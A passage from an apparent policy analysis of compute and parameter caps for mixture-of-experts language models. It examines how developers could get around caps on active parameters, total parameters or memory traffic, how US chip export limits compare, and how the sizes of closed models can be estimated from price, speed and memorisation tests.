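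In that pair the sparser model was more efficient, so having fewer idle weights doesn't always make a model more efficient on hardware. The study also covers only training, and the overheads it considers include communication and idle time as well as memory traffic. It therefore supports only indirectly the idea that a traffic cap would discourage extreme sparsity. At a batch size of one, such a cap wouldn't penalise idle experts.

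### Moving fewer bytes per token

The easiest way to comply with a traffic cap is to use larger batches. A busy provider can collect more users' tokens before each step, though this slows replies and takes more memory for stored context. A provider with few users can make a batch from one request by running 64 attempts at the same problem in parallel. This lowers the traffic per token but multiplies the total computation by 64, so a traffic cap can encourage a company to use more computation on a task.

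Drafting has a similar effect because the main model checks several guessed tokens in one step, and those tokens share the weights it reads. If the rule counts every token the model checks, even rejected guesses lower the average.

A developer could also **reuse experts** by adjusting the router to prefer those already picked for other tokens in the batch. If a batch of 64 tokens could use only 200 of Kimi K3's experts in each layer, expert reads would fall from 9.6 to about 3.1 per token, while every token still used 16 experts. Some tokens would be sent to less suitable experts, which could reduce quality, and a user's answer could depend on what other people had asked. If similar requests use similar experts, a server could reduce reads without either problem by grouping those requests and leaving the router unchanged.

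**Lower precision** reduces the number of bytes read for each weight. If Moonshot AI stored all of Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits, memory traffic at a batch size of one would fall from 134 to about 52 gigabytes per token. At a batch size of 1,024, it would fall by only about 6%, because the routed experts account for nearly all the traffic and are already stored at 4 bits.

### Moving weights to slower memory

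A cap on memory traffic needs a definition of which transfers count, because computers store data in several tiers. A processor has a small, very fast memory built in, with larger and slower high-bandwidth memory beside it. Host memory (the computer's ordinary RAM) and the disk are farther away. If the cap leaves out a tier, a company can move weights there.

Lookup tables are well suited to storage in host memory because the server knows in advance which rows it needs. Engram's developers tested a table of 100 billion parameters held entirely in host memory. Adding it to a dense model with 4 billion parameters reduced the speed by 1.9%, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and adding it to one with 8 billion reduced the speed by 2.8%. The slowdown was small because the server transferred the rows while the chip was computing the first layer.

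Counting traffic from host memory as well would hardly help. Qwen4-35B-A3B reads 2,048 numbers from its table for each token, about 4 kilobytes at 16 bits, compared with roughly 6 gigabytes for its 3 billion active weights. Making the table ten times larger wouldn't change the number of rows the model reads per token. A cap on memory traffic therefore doesn't capture the growth of lookup tables, whichever tier of memory holds them.

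Experts are harder to move, because the router picks them only when the model reaches their layer and each is far larger than a row of a table. Still, Willison (2026) described reports of hobbyists running large models by streaming the experts that each token needs from disk. One person ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. Another ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

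The method has since improved. In *180B Parameters, 32GB of RAM*, a November post on the blog of the AI company Hugging Face, Ziadé (2026) streamed experts from disk using the company's standard software. This setup generated tokens at a speed within 6% of that of Strata, a specialised program that keeps the most-used experts in the graphics card's memory and the rest elsewhere. Data-centre software can similarly load each layer's experts into the chip's memory just before they run and remove them afterwards.

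The memory tier that holds a model's weights affects how fast the model runs. In *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build*, Downing (2026) reported that a home-built server ran Kimi K3 at 3.11 tokens per second with two graphics cards and Intel's Optane memory, which holds more than ordinary RAM but is slower. Moving nearly half the model from Optane into RAM had raised the speed by 41%. At 3.11 tokens per second, the arithmetic with weights comes to about 6.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than 2% of one card's rated speed, so the machine was limited almost entirely by memory.

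A cap on memory traffic can still count experts streamed from disk. If the software copies an expert from disk into the graphics card's memory and the card then reads it from there, a rule that counts the last transfer includes those weights. Counting every transfer would count the same weights twice. The rule misses weights when the arithmetic happens on hardware it doesn't cover, for example when the computer's main processor runs some experts directly from RAM and the rule counts only the graphics card's traffic.

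Some specialised chips avoid the last transfer by keeping the weights in memory built into the processor. A rule that counted bytes from external memory would record almost no weight traffic for them, even if they ran a model as large as Kimi K3. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena restrict their calculations to chips with external memory.

### Limits on chips

US export controls already use memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can move per second. They measure a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance, its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse applications to sell advanced chips to China. Since then, it has reviewed applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory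 bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to other conditions.

Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but only because the export rules don't count the extra speed from sparsity. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which the chip can reach only when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero and it skips them. Without skipping, its speed is 1,979 trillion, which gives a total processing performance of 15,832. The advertised speed would give 31,664, well over the limit. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer type of chip that Adhinarayanan and Jayasena modelled exceeds both limits, with a total processing performance of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

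Leaving experts idle doesn't create this kind of sparsity, because the weights inside each expert are still mostly nonzero. A mixture-of-experts model gains nothing from the feature unless its developer also removes half the weights inside each expert.

Earlier export rules based only on arithmetic left room for chips well suited to generating text. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government would require a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

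A limit on a chip's bandwidth restricts bytes moved per second, while a per-token cap would restrict bytes moved per token. Sixteen H200 chips can hold Kimi K3 and together move about 77 terabytes per second, so at a batch size of one they could read the 134 gigabytes for a token in under 2 milliseconds. Chips with half the bandwidth would take twice as long to move the same number of bytes. A buyer could make up the lost speed by adding chips, without changing the traffic per token.

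The two limits also apply at different times. A chip's bandwidth is fixed when the manufacturer designs it, so an export official can assess it once, before the sale. Traffic per token changes with the batch, the length of the texts and the software, none of which appear in the chip's specifications.

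## Would a cap that combines several counts work better, and could it be checked?

Separate ceilings on active and total parameters would block more evasions than any single count. A single index combining the two would work less well, because a developer could raise one by lowering the other. Anyone can check whether a model with public weights complies. For a closed model, outside estimates of the total can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and the active count is even harder to estimate.

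### Three combinations

The simplest combination sets two limits, and a model must meet both. Suppose a rule allows up to 50 billion active and 1.1 trillion total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 would comply. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would exceed only the total limit, and a dense model with 100 billion parameters would exceed only the active limit.

Wan and colleagues argue for comparing sparse models on compute per token, active parameters and total parameters together, because fixing one still lets the others vary. Three of their designs used almost the same compute per token but had between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters. They also found that the range of designs with a near-optimal loss widened as the training budget grew. If that continues, two ceilings would do little harm to the performance of large models, since a design some way from the ideal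 would do almost as well. But their largest budget was only about a ten-thousandth of Kimi K2's.

An index turns the two counts into one number. The usual choice is the geometric mean:

$$\text{index} = \sqrt{N_{\text{active}} \times N_{\text{total}}}$$

A model at both ceilings in the example has an index of 235 billion. A cap at that value would also allow a dense model with 235 billion parameters, which does nearly five times as much arithmetic per token as the model at both ceilings, or a model with 10 billion active and 5.5 trillion total parameters, which has room for five times as much knowledge. An index therefore suits a regulator who wants to limit overall ability, but it doesn't limit silent reasoning or knowledge separately.

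A rule could also cap the maximum arithmetic the router could assign to one token. For Kimi K3, whose router always picks the same number of experts, that maximum is the usual 104 billion active parameters, and for LongCat-Flash it is 31.3 billion. For a threshold router with no limit on experts per token, it is nearly the total parameter count, so the cap would also restrict how many experts a model can store.

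### Where the square-root rule comes from

People use the geometric mean to guess how large a dense model would have to be to match a sparse one. It seems to have started as a rule of thumb among practitioners. Albert Jiang of Mistral AI, the company behind Mixtral, gave it in a Stanford talk posted in May 2024, according to Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), a machine-written summary. He said the result depends on training quality and on how efficiently the model learns from its tokens. Others may have used the rule earlier.

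| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 117 billion | 24 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.9 billion | 46.7 billion | 25 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 158 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1.04 trillion | 182 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 280 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | 540 billion |

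Mixtral 8x7B and gpt-oss-120b have almost the same index, although gpt-oss-120b is two years newer and far more capable. The index doesn't account for better data or training, so at most it could compare models trained in similar ways.

### Testing the rule against scaling laws

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured what the rule tries to predict. They work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They define efficiency leverage as the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same loss:

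$$\mathrm{EL} = \frac{C_{\text{dense}}}{C_{\text{sparse}}}$$

If both models train on the same amount of text, this is roughly the size of the dense model divided by the active size of the sparse one. The square-root rule therefore amounts to a prediction that

$$\mathrm{EL} = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}}}$$

As a test, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, a model with 0.855 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters. Under the square-root rule, it should match a dense model with 3.9 billion parameters, but it slightly outperformed one with 6.1 billion after both had trained on the same trillion tokens. The rule's estimate was therefore more than a third too low. The rule is more accurate for DeepSeekMoE, an older model they mention, which has 2.8 billion active and 16 billion total parameters. It gives a dense equivalent of 6.7 billion parameters, and DeepSeekMoE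 performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

Their fitted formula helps to explain the difference:

$$\mathrm{EL} \approx (A + 0.0163)^{\,1.23 \,-\, 0.0761\log_{10} C \,-\, 0.117\,g \,+\, 0.0167\,g^2}$$

A is the share of experts that run on each token, C is the training compute in FLOPs, and g is the base-2 logarithm of the experts' granularity. Granularity is twice the model's width divided by an expert's width, so it is higher when experts are smaller. (These bases for the logarithms reproduce the predictions in the paper.)

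Leverage grows with the training budget, which the square-root rule does not include. For Ling-mini-beta's design, the formula gives 4.4 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 7.0 at 10²² FLOPs, while the rule gives 4.5 at any budget. Leverage also depends on expert size. If Ling-mini-beta had the same share of active experts but a granularity of 2 instead of 12, the formula would give 5.1 at 10²² FLOPs. Two models with the same active and total counts can therefore match dense models of different sizes.

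The formula also puts an upper limit on leverage, which the square-root rule does not. A can't fall below zero however many experts a developer adds, so leverage can't exceed about 14.5 at 10²² FLOPs and a granularity of 12. The square-root rule gives a higher figure for any model with more than about 210 times as many total as active parameters. An index based on that rule would penalise developers for adding experts beyond that point, even though by the formula those experts add almost nothing.

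At the scale of current models, the formula could instead give a much larger dense equivalent than the rule. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. The formula gives it a leverage of about 14, which makes it equivalent to a dense model with over 450 billion parameters, compared with 182 billion by the rule. But that calculation uses a training budget 10,000 times larger than those in the main experiments, so little is known about the dense equivalent of a model this large.

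Other work gives the square root some support. In the rule that Liew and colleagues fitted to smaller models, adding experts gives about 56% of the benefit of enlarging the whole model by the same factor. That corresponds to an index of N_total^0.56 × N_active^0.44, which is close to a geometric mean. However, they trained every model on the same number of tokens. In the formula from *Joint Scaling Laws for Mixture of Experts*, the number of experts affects how much a model gains from both active parameters and training data, so the dense equivalent depends on the amount of data. The law in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, has five factors: the two sizes, the amount of data, the number of active experts and the proportion of them that are shared.

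#### The rule underrates memory

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) estimated how large a dense model would have to be to remember well-known texts as accurately as a given sparse model. The table compares those estimates with the square-root rule for six models whose names state both parameter counts ("80B-A3B" means 80 billion total and 3 billion active).

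| Model | Total ÷ active | Dense equivalent by memory | Dense equivalent by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 27 | 51 billion | 15 billion |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 23 | 156 billion | 82 billion |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 | 64 billion | 35 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 11 | 90 billion | 72 billion |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-424B-A47B | 9 | 141 billion | 141 billion |
| ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B | 6 | 89 billion | 119 billion |

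The sparser the model, the more its recall of texts exceeds what the rule predicts. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, matches the recall of a dense model with 667 billion, while the rule predicts about 180 billion. The method can be wrong by up to a factor of two even for dense models, so any single row is weak evidence, but the trend fits the evidence that stored knowledge follows the total parameter count. Under an index cap, a developer could therefore increase a model's knowledge by making it sparser.

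### Which cap stops which evasion?

The table shows whether each method lets a developer get around each cap. "Active" means a cap on mean active FLOPs per token, and "traffic" means a cap on memory traffic that doesn't specify the batch size.

| Method | Active | Total | Traffic | Active and total ceilings | Index | Costliest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experts | Yes | No | With small batches | No | Partly | Yes |
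| Lookup tables | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Variable routing | Yes | Yes | With large batches | If the active ceiling is a mean | If it uses the mean | No |
| Larger batches | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dense model of equal total size | No | Yes | With large batches | No | No | No |
| Splitting into several models | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**More experts.** Extra experts add to memory traffic only in large batches, where the server reads nearly all of them. Under an index, quadrupling total parameters doubles the result, which slows growth in the total, but the developer can offset the increase by cutting active parameters. The "yes" for the costliest path assumes that the router picks a fixed number of experts.

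A cap on total parameters limits lookup tables only if it counts them. A regulator who took the parameter count from the name Qwen4-35B-A3B would miss more than a third of the model. The tables barely change traffic because each token needs only a few rows.

**Variable routing.** A cap on total parameters doesn't restrict how many of them one token uses. In a large batch, sending a token to more experts adds almost no memory traffic, because the server is already reading those experts for other tokens. The two ceilings and the index do restrict this if they count the maximum number of active parameters per token. Counting the maximum instead of the average would raise LongCat-Flash's index only from 123 to 132 billion.

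*Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that batch size changes how many experts a server reads but not how much arithmetic each token requires. Under expert-choice routing, however, batch size can change the arithmetic per token too.

A dense model with the same total size as Kimi K2 would have an index of 1.04 trillion instead of 182 billion, so a cap on the index easily prevents a switch to such a model. A traffic cap does not, at least in large batches, because the sparse and dense versions then both read all their weights at each step.

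A developer wouldn't need to split a model under a cap on active FLOPs or the costliest path, because those caps already leave out idle experts. Splitting makes a traffic cap harder to meet, because it divides users among more models, which leaves each with smaller batches and more traffic per token. Counting all the weights a request can reach would stop splitting under the total cap, the two ceilings and the index.

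Separate ceilings on active and total parameters would therefore block all six methods if the active ceiling applied to the path that activates the most parameters and the total ceiling applied to all the models a request can reach. Neither ceiling would limit the use of an outside database or better training data.

These caps all apply per token, so they don't limit the number of tokens. Limiting total work would still require a budget for the whole task.

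### Reading the size of an open model

If the weights are public, an inspector can get the total from the matrix dimensions listed in the files, by multiplying each matrix's rows by its columns and adding the results. The configuration file gives the number of experts in each layer and the number the router picks. Subtracting the idle experts' parameters from the total leaves the active count.

Calculating the active count by subtracting idle weights from the total requires an exact total. In Kimi K3, 880 routed experts per layer stay idle, and the dimensions Moonshot AI publishes imply that they hold about 2.67 trillion weights in all. Subtracting that from the rounded total of 2.8 trillion gives 126 billion active parameters, about a fifth more than the published 104 billion. The published figure implies a total closer to 2.78 trillion.

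Even with the files, people have to decide which parameters to count. Hugging Face's *MoE Model Sparsity*, a page that compares open models using their configuration files and technical reports, lists Mistral Large 3 at 673 billion total and 39 billion active parameters. Including the part that processes images raises these figures to 675 billion and 41 billion. For GLM-5, the page's number of shared experts is a guess based on earlier models in the family. Such differences are small, but they could decide whether a model close to a ceiling passes.

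Public files also don't prove what a company runs on its servers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a study that tested 31 services offering Meta's open Llama models. The study found that 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the published weights. The difference could come from lower precision, changed settings or another model. A company could also publish a configuration with 8 experts per token and run 16.

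### How the estimate for Kimi K3 went wrong

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed Kimi K3's active count as 50 billion instead of 104 billion. At the time, Moonshot AI had announced the model but not released its weights. Outsiders knew the total size, price, speed and number of experts, but not how many weights always run.

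Writing A for those weights, the correct relation is

$$N_{\text{active}} = \frac{k}{E}\,N_{\text{total}} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)A$$

With A at zero, this gives 50 billion, so the estimate was the lowest value consistent with the public facts. An outsider could have improved on it by looking at Kimi K2, in which about 1.1% of all weights always run. The same share in Kimi K3 would be about 30 billion weights, which would bring the active count to about 80 billion. That is still almost a quarter too low, because Moonshot AI used a larger share of Kimi K3's weights for attention and other parts that always run.

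Under a ceiling of 60 billion active parameters, a regulator relying on the newsletter's figure would have approved a model with nearly twice that many. The square root in the index makes the error smaller. The index would have been 374 billion instead of 540 billion, or 31% too low, while the active count was 52% too low.

### Estimating size from price and speed

One way to estimate a closed model's size is to work backwards from its price and speed. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a model that uses one in eight of its experts costs as much to run quickly on short texts as a dense model half its total size. A model that uses one in four costs as much as a dense model 65% of its total size.

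Suppose a closed model is as fast and cheap as a dense model with 50 billion parameters. Its total would be 50 billion if it is dense, about 77 billion if it runs one in four of its experts, and about 100 billion if it runs one in eight, so the possible totals differ by up to a factor of two. Leaving aside the parts that always run, the active counts would be about 50, 19 and 12.5 billion, which differ by up to a factor of four. This is why Epoch AI considers the total easier to guess from speed than the active count.

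Both guesses also depend on the provider's chips, batch sizes, precision and profit margin. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at more than a factor of two. A provider can easily make a model look bigger or smaller by changing its price or serving it more slowly.

### Testing what a model remembers

A different approach is to estimate a model's size from how much it knows, since a model can't recall more than its weights can hold. Nikolić gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. The test takes 123,000 prompts per model. Nikolić then estimated the size of each of 19 dense open models from its accuracy, using the other 18 to calibrate the estimate. Every estimate was within a factor of two of the actual size.

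For sparse models, the method gives only a lower bound. Nikolić reports that the bound was valid for all 16 sparse models tested, at between 11% and 86% of the true size. The 86% figure is probably a mistake, because it assumes that WizardLM-2 8x22B has 176 billion parameters (8 times 22 billion). Microsoft built that model on Mixtral 8x22B, which has about 140 billion parameters according to Epoch AI, so the bound of 151 billion would be too high. For the other 15 models, the bounds ranged from 11% to 60% of the true size.

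A valid lower bound could prove that a model exceeds a ceiling, but not that it complies. The bounds for closed models are also loose. Nikolić's lower bounds are 433 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The largest dense model available for comparison had 405 billion parameters, which makes it hard to establish much higher bounds. Nikolić does not claim that the method works against a developer who tries to defeat it, for example by training a model to forget famous books.

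#### Rare facts

Li asked models about 1,400 obscure facts, such as when a small museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. The questions fall into seven levels of difficulty. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score. Li uses this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores.

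When Li left out each open model in turn, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of three. The band meant to contain 90% of models extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were much larger, with Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, estimated at about 18 billion and Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion. Among sparse models, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores and active size 41%, so the test is a poor guide to active parameters.

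| Closed model | Estimated total | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

Grok-4's size later became public, so it can be used to check the estimate. The commentator Alan D. Thompson, who had earlier estimated 3 trillion parameters, gives the public figure as 3 trillion too. That is well within the band, but a band that wide would probably contain the true size even if the estimate were poor. A ceiling of 3 trillion parameters would fall inside the bands for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4, so the test couldn't show whether any of them complied.

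The estimates depend heavily on how the researcher scores the answers. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers repeated the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that over 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they didn't trust either. Li replied that other reasonable settings gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version, which the table uses, removes 89 questions and no longer penalizes wrong answers.

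The two kinds of memory test also give very different estimates. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's central estimate is 122 billion parameters and Li's is 2.2 trillion, 18 times as many. Nikolić treats the result for a closed model as a basis for a lower bound, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but a regulator could do little with such a range.

A developer could lower the estimate without removing any weights by training the model to say "I don't know" more often. The score rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, so a 5-point drop halves the estimate. This seems to have happened by accident with Claude Opus, whose estimate fell from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Letting a model reason before it answers can raise the estimate. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 17.3 points higher with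 reasoning switched on, equivalent to a twelvefold increase in size.

A more basic problem is that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the weights. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) found that leading models had stored nearly all the facts in its tests but failed to recall many of them. A developer who improved recall would therefore make a model look larger.

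Public discussion of closed models also focuses on total size. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) repeats an industry estimate of about 8 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Mythos 5 but gives no active count. To check a cap on active parameters in a closed model, a regulator would need the model's layer dimensions, the router settings on the company's servers, and a way to confirm that those settings were in use.
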